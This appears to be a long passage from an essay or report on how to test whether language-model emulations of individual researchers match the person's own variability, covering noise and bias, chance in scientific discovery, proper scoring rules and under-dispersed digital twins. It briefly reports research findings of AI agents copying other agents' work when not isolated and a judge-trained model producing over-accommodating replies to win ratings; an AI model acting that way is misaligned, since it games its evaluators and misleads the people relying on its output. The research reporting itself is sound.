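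Even the last column may overstate how well the twins in Toubia and colleagues' data match individuals, because twins can beat random guessing by knowing how people in general answer. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, repeated the test with other models, which scored between 67.8% and 72.0%. On single questions, most of the correlations between people's answers and their twins' answers were below 0.30. For about half of the tasks, chance could explain the correlations. An emulation of one researcher needs information about who gave which answer. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, point out that shuffling a set of simulated answers among the participants would remove all of that information but leave the overall distribution unchanged.

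The results also depend on what the emulation has to predict. Park and colleagues' participants played economic games for real money, and their choices two weeks apart differed by an average of 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. The simulation based on interviews and surveys missed by 0.29, while predicting the average choice for everyone missed by 0.28. So the simulations came close to people's own consistency on attitudes but fell well short of it on choices about money, where knowing more about the person did not help. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to infer a researcher's conduct from her stated opinions.

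### Biased emulations inside the band

Kahneman's basic equation for error is *mean squared error = bias² + noise²*, where bias is the average error and noise is the scatter around it. The tolerance band applies only to the total, so an emulation with little noise can fall within it even when bias makes up almost all of the permitted error.

Suppose a developer's estimates for a certain kind of task average 20 hours, with a standard deviation of 5. Two of her own estimates typically differ by 5 × √2, or about 7 hours. An emulation that always answers 25 hours is also typically about 7 hours away from her next estimate, because √(5² + 5²) is the same number. It passes the test even though it is always 5 hours too high. (One that always answered 20 would be only 5 hours away, closer to her than she is to herself.)

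The bias matters once someone relies on the emulation repeatedly. Over a hundred such tasks, the developer's high and low estimates would largely cancel out. Her totals on two occasions would differ by about 70 hours if the errors were independent, but the emulation's total would be 500 hours too high. Some of this cancelling appears in Grimstad and Jørgensen's data, where adding up the estimates for all six repeated tasks reduced the typical difference from 50% to 36%.

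Toubia and colleagues asked participants whether they would accept a vaccine that had a 5% chance of killing them but protected them from a flu that killed 10% of those who caught it. About 45% refused in each of two rounds, compared with 4% of their simulated twins. Individuals may have changed their minds between rounds, but the group's refusal rate hardly moved, so occasion noise can't explain the gap. Zhang and Ma found simulated refusal rates between 0.2% and 9.4% with five other models.

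A better test would check the average error separately for each kind of problem and allow only the remaining scatter to be as large as the person's own. The allowance should also depend on the problem. Ulery and colleagues' examiners were much more consistent on easy prints than on difficult ones, so a single figure of 90% would be too lenient for the easy prints and too strict for the difficult ones. Using a single figure could be dangerous in safety research. Suppose the researcher is 90% consistent overall but would never approve a model that had failed its safety tests. An emulation that approved such a model one time in ten would be outside her range, whatever its average score.

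### Memory and the interval between tests

Grimstad and Jørgensen say that a fair measure of inconsistency requires people to have forgotten their first answer and learned nothing significant since giving it. Someone who remembers the first answer can repeat it, which makes people look more consistent than they are. The band is then too narrow, and the emulation looks worse than it should.

How much memory raises agreement depends on how memorable the case is. Some of Ulery and colleagues' fingerprint examiners saw the same print twice within the first test, usually about a week apart. In 92.2% of these cases they made the same judgment about whether the print was good enough to identify someone, compared with 89.7% after seven months. Memory can therefore have added only a little to their agreement, which is plausible for people who look at fingerprints all day.

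Survey answers may be easier to remember. Park and colleagues compared their participants' consistency over two weeks with reliability estimates from surveys repeated over several years, and found it was higher for 108 of 131 questions. They expected this because few attitudes change in two weeks. But remembering earlier answers would also raise consistency, and the comparison can't separate the effect of memory from that of stable attitudes. A longer interval gives people more time to forget their answers, but also more time for real changes of mind, which are not occasion noise.

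### From repeated questions to open research

A survey participant chooses from a list of answers, but the researcher faced with the thousand copies has to decide what the question means, which approaches are available and when to give up. Whether she does the same thing twice depends on how finely we describe what she did. Even fingerprint examiners look less consistent when their judgments are divided more finely. When Ulery and colleagues sorted judgments of a print's usefulness into two categories, examiners repeated 89.7% of them; with three categories, they repeated 84.6%. The researcher may be fairly consistent if we sort her work only into proofs, experiments and refusals, but if we compare the proofs line by line, she will probably never repeat herself, and nearly any emulation would fall within her range of variation.

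A research project is a series of choices, each of which affects the next. If a researcher would repeat each choice 90% of the time, independently of the others, she would repeat a series of twenty only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). Errors in opposite directions cancel out when a developer adds up estimates, but an early difference in a series of choices can lead to different later questions. A researcher could therefore answer short questions very consistently and still produce quite different projects from the same starting problem.

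A more basic obstacle is that the researcher can meet a problem for the first time only once. After a month on a failed proof, she will know that the proof fails, however long we wait before asking her again. We can restart an emulation a hundred times with no memory of the earlier runs and count how often it tries a proof, but we can see only one first attempt from her. If she runs an experiment, her chance of doing so could have been 90% or 10%. Kahneman likewise says that noise in general is completely invisible in a single decision.

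We therefore have to use comparable problems to estimate how much her answers to a new problem would vary. As Kahneman explains, we can measure how much judgments vary without knowing the correct answer, so we could give the researcher short descriptions of dozens of unsolved problems and ask how she would start on each. Some months later we could repeat a few of them, hidden among new ones as in Grimstad and Jørgensen's study. By then she might well have forgotten a plan that took her five minutes. This would give us a reasonable estimate of how much her first plans vary, but we would learn less about what she does after a month of work.

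We would then have to assume that she varies about as much on the thousand copies as on problems of similar difficulty. Ulery and colleagues found that examiners' own ratings of difficulty predicted how often they would repeat a decision, which gives this assumption some support. But the estimate could still be far off for any one problem, because the examiners were very consistent on some pairs of prints and very inconsistent on others.

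We could also give the problem to several of her colleagues, who can each see it for the first time. Their answers would vary more than hers because they also differ from one another in stable ways, so we would have to scale the variation down. Ulery and colleagues found that, for fingerprints from different people, examiners disagreed with themselves about 70% as often as with each other. The proportion could easily be lower among researchers, whose training and tastes probably differ more than those of examiners doing the same job.

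Both methods require deciding which problems or colleagues are comparable. The thousand-copies problem might resemble the researcher's earlier work on networks, where she nearly always looked for a proof, or the loosely defined problems that she sometimes declined and sometimes tested with small models. The first comparison would give her a narrow band and the second a wide one, and choosing between them already requires a view about how she thinks.

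## Chance in what an individual scientist discovers

Small differences in a researcher's choices can add up over a long project, and so can accidents in her surroundings. For example, a student may leave, a useful paper may come out a week late, or an experiment may give an odd result because someone forgot to change a setting. Two runs of the same scientist from the same starting point could lead to different discoveries, and one might lead to none.

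Alexander Fleming's discovery of penicillin depended on several such accidents. In September 1928 he returned from holiday to his laboratory at St Mary's Hospital in London and noticed that mould had contaminated a dish of bacteria and that the bacteria near it were dissolving. The spore had probably drifted up from the floor below, where a colleague was growing moulds. Ronald Hare, who had worked in the same department, later found that he could not reproduce the effect with the usual laboratory procedure. Penicillin does little to bacteria that have already finished growing, so the mould had to start growing first. Hare found that London had a cool spell after Fleming left, which would have favoured the mould, and then warmer days that let the bacteria grow.

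A perfect copy of Fleming who went on holiday in a hot week would probably have come back to an ordinary spoiled dish, with no clearing in the bacteria around the mould. Fleming's reaction to the clearing depended much less on chance. Some years earlier he had discovered lysozyme, an enzyme that dissolves bacteria, after seeing the same kind of clearing around mucus from his own nose. A faithful emulation of Fleming should be just as ready to notice dissolving bacteria, but we can't reasonably require it to repeat a discovery that probably depended on the weather.

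### A discovery that needs five turns

Suppose a discovery depends on five turning points, such as following up an odd result or asking the right colleague. At each one the researcher takes the right turn with probability 0.7, independently of the others. An exact copy of her makes the discovery with probability 0.7⁵, or 17%. Two exact copies working separately both make the discovery only 3% of the time. If ten copies work separately, at least one succeeds 84% of the time.

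Suppose the researcher did make the discovery, and an evaluator who thinks her emulation is as likely to be faithful as not runs it once on the same problem. A faithful emulation would fail 83% of the time, and we can assume that an unfaithful one would fail 98% of the time. If the run fails, the evaluator's confidence that the emulation is faithful should drop only from 50% to 46%. If it succeeds, that confidence should rise to 89%. A missed discovery is therefore weak evidence of infidelity, while a repeated one is fairly strong evidence of fidelity, as long as the emulation had not read about the discovery.

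Ten failures in a row would lower the evaluator's confidence to about 16% if the runs were independent, but they might not be. If all ten start without something the original happened to have, like Fleming's cool week, they will all fail however faithful the emulation is.

These numbers also depend on whether the researcher gets another chance after missing a turn. If she gets a second try at every turn, her chance at each rises to 91% and her chance of making the discovery rises to 62%. A single failure would then lower the evaluator's confidence to 28%. Second tries are common in some kinds of research. A flaw in a safety test will probably show up again next week, but if Fleming had missed the mould, he would have washed the dish and lost his chance to notice it.

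### Discoveries that several people make

The history of science seems to give chance a smaller role. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), the sociologist Robert Merton points to thousands of "multiples", cases in which scientists independently made similar discoveries. These cases suggest that a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge exists and enough people pay attention to the problem. Merton had earlier proposed that all discoveries are in principle multiples. One of his examples, discussed in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, is Henry Cavendish. Many of Cavendish's discoveries remained unknown after his death until other people made them again.

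Multiples show only that somebody would make a discovery, so a faithful copy of a scientist might not make the same discoveries as the original. Suppose ten researchers each have the 17% chance from the example above. At least one of them makes the discovery 84% of the time. Two or more make it 52% of the time, so it is more likely than not to be a multiple, even though each researcher would probably miss it.

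Merton recognised that historians know who made a discovery but usually don't know how many others worked on the same problem without solving it. He therefore says discoveries are inevitable only under "certain, still poorly identified, conditions". He also regards a scientific genius as equivalent to a considerable number of other scientists, because others would eventually have made the same discoveries, but it would have taken many of them.

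Independent discovery is also less common than the famous examples suggest. Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reviews several attempts to measure it and estimates that other scientists independently duplicate about 2% to 3% of papers. If that were the constant annual chance of duplication, a discovery that one scientist abandoned would have a 54% to 67% chance of still being unmade twenty years later. Important problems attract more people, and if the annual chance for these is 10%, as Clancy supposes, only 12% of such discoveries would remain unmade after twenty years.

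The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, in *Select Publication Abstracts*, summarises two studies from the 1970s that attribute multiples (discoveries made independently by more than one person) largely to chance. In the first, he found that a Poisson distribution, which describes how often independent rare events occur, predicted almost all the variation in how many people had made each discovery. If each possible discovery has one discoverer on average, this distribution implies that 37% have none, 37% exactly one and 26% two or more. The second study covered 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors. Chance was the best-supported explanation in it, followed by the spirit of the times and then genius.

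Simonton concluded that a large proportion of possible discoveries are never made. This is the weakest part of his argument, because nobody can count missed discoveries. Different assumptions about how scientists work can produce the same distribution of multiples but imply very different numbers of missed discoveries.

Philosophers have similarly asked whether science as a whole could have been equally successful while reaching different conclusions. Ian Hacking called those who think it could contingentists and those who think it couldn't inevitabilists. *Science as It Could Have Been* (2015), edited by Léna Soler, Emiliano Trizio and Andrew Pickering, was the first volume devoted to the issue, according to Kidd's *Other Histories, Other Sciences*. In a well-known contingentist case, James Cushing argued that physicists might have adopted David Bohm's version of quantum mechanics if events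 in the 1920s had gone differently. Particles always have definite positions in Bohm's version, unlike in the standard interpretation, but the two predict the same results for ordinary experiments. If Cushing is right, two runs of the same physicist could agree about every measurement and still defend different theories.

Showing that a different science would have been as good as ours is much harder than imagining one. Trizio, in *Scientific realism and the contingency of the history of science*, notes that alternative histories become problematic once we impose epistemological conditions on them. Aylward, in *Against Defaultism and Towards Localism in the Contingency/Inevitability Conversation*, favours judging contingency case by case instead of for all of science at once. This approach seems right for emulations too. A short proof that can be reached by several routes should recur across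 runs more often than an observation that depended on a particular mouldy dish.

Clancy describes a study by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger of the First World War, which largely cut off scientists on each side from the other side's journals and conferences. They compared the titles of papers and found that the two sides' topics grew steadily less similar until the war ended. The countries also had different wartime needs, so isolation may not explain all of the divergence, but the study is some evidence that scientists who read different papers soon start to work on different things.

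### Luck and ability over a career

Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, studied 2,887 physicists with careers of at least twenty years. They counted each paper's citations over ten years and found that a physicist's most cited paper was equally likely to be any of their papers, from the first to the last. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, while John Fenn published his prizewinning work late in his career, after Yale had forced him to retire. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) reports the same pattern in other creative fields, including film and music.

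Timing was random, but the physicists were not interchangeable. When Sinatra and colleagues drew every paper's impact from the same distribution for everyone, their model did not match the data. They got a much better match with the following formula:

*impact of a paper = Q × p*

*Q* is a constant for each scientist, and *p* is the potential of a particular project, which the model draws at random from the same distribution for every scientist. *Q* was stable over a career. For 95.1% of the 823 scientists with at least 50 papers, *Q* differed between the first and second halves of their career by no more than chance would produce.

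On a logarithmic scale, the variance of *p* was 0.93 and the variance of *Q* was 0.21, so differences between scientists account for only about 18% of the variation in the impact of single papers. With the other held fixed, an increase of one standard deviation multiplies a paper's citations by about 1.6 for the scientist's *Q* and by about 2.6 for the project's *p*.

This doesn't mean that 82% of a discovery is luck, because *p* includes everything that varies between a scientist's papers, including good judgement about a particular project and the changing interests of the people who cite it. The papers also address different problems, so they are not reruns of one project. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) obtains similar results with a different model, so the data may not require this division into ability and luck. The study does support a limited prediction about emulations.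 If we ran the researcher's career again, her average impact would probably be similar, but her best paper could easily be a different one.

Simonton (2021), in *Scientific Creativity*, gives a reason to expect the best ideas to vary most. He defines an idea's creativity as *c = (1 − p)u(1 − v)*, where *p* is the probability that the idea comes to the scientist at the start, *u* is how useful it turns out to be, and *v* is how much the scientist already knew about its usefulness. An idea with *p* = 0.2, *u* = 0.8 and *v* = 0.5 scores 0.32. If the scientist had been 90% likely to think of it at the start, it would score 0.04.

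On this definition, copies of the researcher would tend to share their routine first ideas and differ in their most creative ones. But the definition doesn't determine how much they would differ over several months, because an idea that is unlikely at the start may become quite likely later. Simonton thinks its arrival depends on outside stimuli and chance associations, as when Archimedes took his bath.

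### Running the same thing again

Nobody has rerun a human scientist, but Salganik, Dodds and Watts reran a small music market in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). Across two experiments, 14,341 people could listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly assigned the others to one of eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier participants in that world had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads in every world.

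The same song did well in some worlds and badly in others. The songs that people preferred when they chose independently rarely did badly, and the least preferred rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Outcomes varied more in the second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity and so made earlier choices more prominent.

A researcher's early results affect her later choices in a similar way. If her first small experiment on the thousand copies works, she will probably run another, and if it fails she may turn to theory. But we can't infer from the music experiment how far her projects would diverge, because each world contained different people, whereas each run of an emulation starts with the same mind. The songs also had no right answer that could correct the market. *Leading the Herd Astray* reports a follow-up with 12,207 participants in which researchers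 inverted the songs' true popularity, and for most songs the false popularity became real. A researcher misled by a bug may lose months to it, but believing the result will not make it true, and further experiments may well expose the mistake.

AI research agents allow a closer comparison, because many copies of one model can start on the same task. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 agents the same ten years of trading data for one investment fund and asked them to test six hypotheses about how the market had changed. Of these agents, 100 ran on Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and 50 on its Opus 4.6. They worked in isolation, because in trial runs without isolation some agents had found and copied others' work.

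The agents often reached different results. On trading volume, agents that measured it in dollars typically found growth of 6.1% a year, while agents that counted shares found a decline of 4.6%. This choice explained 95% of the variation between agents on that question. Agents that made the same choice got nearly the same answer, so the build-up of small accidents added very little to the differences. On market efficiency, no single choice explained even a fifth of the variation.

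*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) found similar disagreement on three other datasets, where separate runs often reached opposite conclusions about whether the data supported a hypothesis. That study varied the model and the wording of the instructions, so its results differ more than those from repeated runs of one model with the same instructions would.

Some differences between runs are not due to chance. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents given different personas reached conclusions that matched their assigned beliefs. On an immigration dataset that 42 human teams had analysed, the agents reproduced 72% of the gap between human researchers of different ideologies. An emulation should preserve such a leaning if the original has one. Reading one finished report would rarely expose the leaning, since 86% of the agents' reports passed an AI review of their methods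 and 78% passed review by a majority of human experts.

These tasks are much smaller than months of open research. The agents received their question and data, and no outside accident could change what they worked on. The results show that copies of one model can disagree even under nearly identical conditions, but a long project could make them diverge much further.

### What should change least between runs

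The researcher's choice of method should vary less than her results, and Gao and Xiao found this pattern in their agents. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents chose a method based on autocorrelation, while every Opus agent chose variance ratios. Two Sonnet agents picked at random would therefore both choose autocorrelation about 76% of the time, but a Sonnet agent and an Opus agent would choose the same method at most 13% of the time. Agents that used autocorrelation could still get results with opposite signs, depending on whether they kept the minus signs in the calculation. An evaluator who compared only the final answers would have missed that these agents shared a method.

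A stable habit can't identify an individual if everyone shares it. All 150 agents fitted a straight trend line to the data, so this choice was perfectly stable but did not distinguish Sonnet from Opus. It did distinguish the agents from people, since 58% of human teams on a similar task had used an approach that no agent chose.

A habit may also last only while the runs are kept apart. After the agents read the five top-rated reports, 71% of those using autocorrelation switched to the method in the reports. An emulation that gave up its methods this easily would be a poor copy of a researcher who is stubborn about hers, even if it matched her perfectly when working alone.

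Her choice of problem is probably less stable than her method, because it depends on what she reads and who she talks to, as the wartime papers suggest. It may also reveal less about her. Clancy describes work by Hill and Stein on structural biologists, who try to determine the shapes of proteins. More teams worked on a protein when the information available beforehand suggested that a paper on it would be widely cited. An emulation that chose the problem everyone considered important would often match the researcher, but it would match most of her colleagues too. The problems she takes up when others ignore them, and the popular ones she declines, would be more informative.

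Chance should rarely change the researcher's standard of proof, meaning how much evidence she needs before she claims a result. She may well have a personal threshold, as fingerprint examiners seem to, but none of these rerun studies measured it. An evaluator could measure it even when every run ends differently. Suppose ten runs on the thousand copies produce two proofs, five experiments and three abandoned attempts. If the researcher has never announced a result without repeating the experiment, the evaluator can check whether the emulation did the same in the five experimental runs. An emulation that announced a result after a single trial would be out of character, even if the result was correct and the researcher would have found it herself.

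## Whether to aim for one best answer or a range of plausible ones

Suppose someone runs the researcher's emulation ten times on the thousand copies and gets a mixture of proofs, experiments and refusals. They have to decide what counts as the emulation's answer. Its builders could have aimed for the one response the researcher is most likely to give, so that every run comes out the same. Or they could have aimed for her within-person spread, the probabilities of the different responses she could give, so that the runs differ about as much as her own attempts would.

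Suppose there is a 60% chance that she turns to theory, a 30% chance that she runs an experiment and a 10% chance that she declines.

### How a guesser beats a perfect copy

A perfect copy of the researcher makes each choice as often as she does: theory 60% of the time, an experiment 30% and declining 10%. If the two take up the problem independently, both choose theory 36% of the time, both run an experiment 9% of the time and both decline 1% of the time, so they agree 46% of the time. She would agree with herself equally often if she could meet the problem fresh twice. A program that always answers "theory" agrees with her 60% of the time.

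If we divide each score by her self-consistency, as Park and colleagues did in their survey study, the perfect copy scores 100% and the program scores 130% (0.60 ÷ 0.46), even though the program never gives two of her three responses, running an experiment and declining. Always giving a person's most likely answer can never score below 100% on this measure, though the advantage shrinks as the person becomes more predictable. If she chose theory 90% of the time and split the rest evenly, the program would score 110%. An evaluator who sees a score well above 100% should suspect that the emulation has stopped varying its answers.

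Accuracy is a reasonable score for a single guess. To score a range, the emulation has to state probabilities, and the evaluator needs a proper scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they actually believe. It is strictly proper if every other report does worse. Two common rules are strictly proper:

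- **Log score:** minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened.
- **Brier score:** the sum of the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and the outcome, counting what happened as 1 and everything else as 0.

Lower is better for both. If the emulation states 60%, 30% and 10%, and the researcher runs an experiment, its log score is −ln 0.3, or 1.20, and its Brier score is 0.6² + 0.7² + 0.1², or 0.86. Over many problems like this one, the averages would be:

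| Stated chances of theory, experiment, declining | Accuracy of the top answer | Average log score | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% (her actual chances) | 60% | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| 98%, 1%, 1% | 60% | 1.85 | 0.78 |
| One third each | 33% (picking at random) | 1.10 | 0.67 |

The overconfident forecast is as accurate as the correct one because accuracy depends only on which answer is ranked most likely. *Prediction scores*, a guide for the statistics package inlabru, explains that scores that are proper but not strictly proper ignore some aspect of the prediction. By both rules, the overconfident forecast scores worse than one made knowing nothing about her. A forecast that gave theory 100% would get an infinitely bad log score the first time she did anything else.

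The two kinds of score also give different results on real data. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) had four language models answer survey questions as people with given demographics, and compared the models with a lookup table of how real people in each demographic group had answered. On American attitudes, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and the table both put the right answer first 58.9% of the time, but Sonnet's average log score was worse (0.84, against 0.81 for the table). None of the four models beat the table on the log score or the Brier score.

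Proper scores are practical for emulations because they require only one answer from the researcher on each problem, so she never has to work on the same problem twice.

### Strategies that have no average

When the answer is a number, a single best guess is often an average, which may be an answer the person would never give. Suppose the researcher gives a side project either one month or a year, with equal probability. The guess with the smallest expected squared error is six and a half months, which she never chooses.

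Research strategies usually can't be averaged. For example, there is nothing halfway between looking for a proof and running an experiment. If each needs six months, someone who spends three months on each may well finish neither.

Taking the most common choice at each step doesn't solve this. Suppose the researcher is equally likely to follow any of these plans for the thousand copies:

1. Assume that the copies are identical, look for a proof and claim a general result.
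2. Assume that the copies are identical, run an experiment and claim a limited result.
3. Let the copies differ, look for a proof and claim a limited result.

Two of the three plans assume identical copies, two look for a proof and two claim a limited result. An emulation that followed the majority on each choice would do all three. That could be a sensible plan, but it isn't one of hers. An emulation that aims for a single answer therefore has to pick a whole plan instead of combining the most common choices.

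### Picking the best of many runs

A common compromise is to run the emulation many times and use the best result. Even if every run is faithful, the results people use then have a different distribution from the runs as a whole.

Suppose a researcher would run an experiment 30% of the time, attempt a proof 60% of the time and decline the problem 10% of the time, and an emulation matches these rates. If a judge picks the best of ten runs, preferring experiments to proofs and proofs to refusals, it will pick an experiment 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰). It will pick a refusal only if all ten runs decline, which has a one in ten billion chance of happening.

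The same thing can happen with mistakes. If 1% of runs contain an argument that is wrong but very persuasive, a batch of a hundred runs will include at least one such argument 63% of the time. A judge who falls for such arguments will choose one in most batches.

Training a model to earn high ratings from a judge applies similar pressure. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) trained a small language model to predict the next line of everyday conversations. In one version, a second model acted as the judge, rating how well each generated line matched the meaning and content of the real one. The ratings rose throughout training, but the average log-probability the trained model gave the real lines fell from −3.56 to −4.4, and to −10.2 when the model reasoned before answering. The model had learned to write long, over-accommodating replies that the judge rated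 highly but people would not have written.

When Gandhi and colleagues instead trained the model on the log-probability of the real lines, the average rose to −1.24. Human raters then preferred its lines to the real ones in about half of 100 comparisons, whereas the judge-trained versions never won. The effect may differ in size when picking the best of ten, which doesn't change the model as training does. But the experiment shows that a judge's approval can rise while resemblance to people falls.

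### How much simulated people vary

Most of the evidence on ranges comes from surveys in which each simulated person answers a question once. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran 19 new studies with people from Toubia and colleagues' dataset. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 each person's earlier answers and compared its responses with that person's on 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job. The average correlation between people and their simulated twins was 0.20. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, a pattern called under-dispersion, and the difference was statistically significant on 140.

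The twins' accuracy was 0.748, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.734 for the same model without any personal information and 0.629 for random answers. Personal information raised the correlation more, from 0.08 to 0.20. Peng and colleagues explain the difference with an example of two people who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins based on demographics might both answer 3, while twins based on everything known about them might answer 3 and 5. All four answers are off by one point, but only the second pair ranks the two people correctly.

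Under-dispersion isn't necessarily a fault in an emulation that aims for a single answer, because someone guessing from weak information should stay close to the average. If guesses correlate at 0.20 with the true answers, the ones with the smallest squared error have a standard deviation about 20% as large as that of the answers. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) reanalysed these data and found that the twins' spread was typically 63% of the human spread, which is too small for a realistic sample of people but too large for good guesses. Consistent with this, the paper also found that giving everyone the average human answer was more accurate than using the language model in all four datasets it examined.

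Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, tested more directly what simulated answers resemble. They described 14,000 European Social Survey respondents, 500 from each of 28 countries, to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, using 31 facts about each person, including country, age, health and personal values. The models then answered 15 attitude questions as each person. Suchecki and Florès also used a regression fitted to other respondents to estimate the typical answer for someone with the same 31 facts.

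| | Correlation with the typical answer for the profile | Correlation with the actual person |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| The real respondents | 0.44 | – |

The simulated answers followed the profile more closely than real people's answers did, and mostly failed to match the person's own. The regression's predictions correlated at 0.44 with the person's actual answers, though it had the advantage of being fitted to other people's answers to the same questions.

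However, the models were not simply giving the typical answer, because their average answers were off by about half a standard deviation. For example, both models greatly overstated people's interest in politics. Simulated answers were clearly closer than real ones to the typical answer only after Suchecki and Florès removed these average shifts.

Simulated answers can also vary more than human ones, as Gemini's did on six of the 15 questions and GPT-5-mini's did on two. When asked whether children should learn obedience, GPT-5-mini relied so heavily on how much a person valued following rules that differences between profiles alone produced more variation than exists among real people's answers. An emulation of the researcher could similarly rely too heavily on a fondness for proofs in her record, and turn her 60% chance of choosing theory into 95%.

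Unusual people may be especially hard to reproduce. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave four older models people's Facebook posts and had them answer a personality questionnaire as those people. The models' answers often scored near the middle of the scale for people whose real scores were very high or very low, and giving the models more posts did not reliably help. This is discouraging for emulating researchers, who would usually be chosen for the ways they differ from the average.

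### Variation across people and within one person

Nearly all of these results concern how much people differ from one another, not how much one person varies. In a group of a hundred researchers, 60 might always choose theory, 30 always run experiments and 10 always decline. Their answers to any problem would look just like those of a hundred perfect copies of our researcher, even though each of them is completely predictable and she is not. An emulation could therefore match the group's answers perfectly and still be wrong about how much any member varies.

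Toubia and colleagues' data include repeated answers given about four weeks apart. Ahn and colleagues used these to estimate that 61% of the variation around the average answer came from stable differences between people. The other 39% changed from one occasion to the next.

Making simulated answers more varied doesn't necessarily bring them closer to the answers of the people being simulated. When Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers, the spread of its simulated answers rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread. But Ahn and colleagues report that the model then captured less of people's stable, question-specific differences, which fell from 4.3 to 1.7 percentage points of the total variation.

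Suchecki and Florès also checked whether asking a simulated person the same questions again would restore the missing variation. GPT-5-mini answered the 15 questions three times for each of 1,000 profiles, with no memory of its earlier answers. All three answers were the same in 58% of cases. The variation between runs was only 12% as large as the human variation that the profiles left unexplained.

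We cannot tell from that 12% whether a simulated person varies as much as a real one, because the unexplained human variation includes stable differences between people who share a profile. The variation between GPT-5-mini's runs was about 10% of all the variation in human answers, whereas Ahn and colleagues estimated that 39% of the variation in human answers came from changes between occasions. This comparison is rough because the questions and countries were different, and the gap could easily be smaller or larger, but it suggests that simulated people repeat themselves more than real people do.

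### Getting a range out of a language model

One reason for this repetition is that chat models are bad at choosing at random. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick one of two options, with a 70% chance of the first and 30% of the second. It picked the first in all 200 attempts. When they asked it to write down the probabilities instead, it gave 70% and 30%. When it posed as survey respondents, it gave the same answer all 50 times for 57% of the combinations of respondent and question. GPT-4o is an old model, but five other families of chat models also picked certain numbers too often when asked for random ones. Training models to follow instructions made the problem worse in each of the three families that Jang and colleagues could compare.

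An evaluator who runs such an emulation fifty times and gets a proof every time has therefore learned little about the researcher's range. A simple remedy is to ask the emulation how probable each answer is, then pick one with a random-number generator. On 100 opinion questions, asking GPT-4o directly for the population's distribution of answers produced less than half the error of adding up simulated respondents' answers.

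Describing a distribution isn't always the better method. *BehaviorBench* (2026), a set of tests of how well models predict human behaviour, uses both methods, and models that did well with one did not always do well with the other. Centaur-70B, a model trained on data about human behaviour, came second when it gave single answers and last when it had to describe whole distributions. Describing a distribution also requires a list of options. The researcher's emulation can state its chances of choosing theory, experiment or refusal, but it can't list every proof she might attempt.

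### The case for one answer and the case for a range

People who want a single answer can point out that a team with one budget can follow only one plan. If the team gets a list of three plans with probabilities, it still has to choose between them, when it wanted the researcher's judgement. The most likely answer is also right more often than a random draw, 60% of the time versus 46% in the example.

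A single best answer is also easier to check. One answer from the researcher shows whether a guess was right, but it gives little evidence about whether a probability was. If an emulation put the chances of theory, experiment and declining at 50%, 35% and 15% on every problem, instead of the correct 60%, 30% and 10%, an evaluator would need her answers to about 340 problems before the gap in average log score reached twice its standard error. For the overconfident forecast of 98%, the evaluator would need only about 14 answers.

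A range addresses the first two points because it already contains the single answer. A team that needs one plan can take the most probable one, and it also learns that she would have done something else 40% of the time. The team couldn't learn that from an emulation that only ever gives "theory" as its answer. The point about checking is stronger, but it is a reason to be modest about exact probabilities, not to replace them with certainty.

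A range matters most when many copies work on the same problem, as in proposals to run many imitated researchers. If a hundred copies all give her most likely answer, they will all look for a proof, and the last 99 may add very little. If the copies instead varied as she does, about 60 would look for a proof, about 30 would run experiments, and about 10 would say that the problem looks badly posed. If she has a particular good idea in 5% of attempts, there is a 92% chance that at least one of fifty varied copies will have it, while copies that always give her most likely answer will never have it.

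Her failures change in the same way. Suppose she overlooks a certain kind of flaw in a safety test 2% of the time. An emulation that always gives her most likely response will never overlook it. That is useful to people who only want good reviews, but it misleads people who want to know how often a reviewer like her would miss the flaw. If she overlooks a subtler flaw 60% of the time, the same emulation will miss it every time, and so will every copy asked to check the first one's work. If three copies instead varied as she does and worked independently, there would be a 78% chance that at least one of them caught it.

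The best objection to relying on a range is that its rare answers are the hardest to trace back to the person. If the researcher has given 300 first plans and never proposed abandoning the usual definition of safety, an evaluator can be about 95% confident that her chance of doing so on similar problems is below 1%, but can't tell whether it is 0.5% or zero. An emulation that proposes it in 0.5% of runs would fit her record. In ten thousand runs it would make the proposal about fifty times, and nobody could tell whether the idea came from her or from the model.

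## Telling a person's own variability from a model's ignorance of them

An emulation might give a 50% chance that the researcher would look for a proof about the thousand copies and a 50% chance that she would run an experiment. She may be torn, so that she would choose a proof on some days and an experiment on others, in which case an emulation that picks at random behaves as she does. Or she may have a settled preference that the emulation's builders don't know, in which case about half of its random picks will be ones she would never make.

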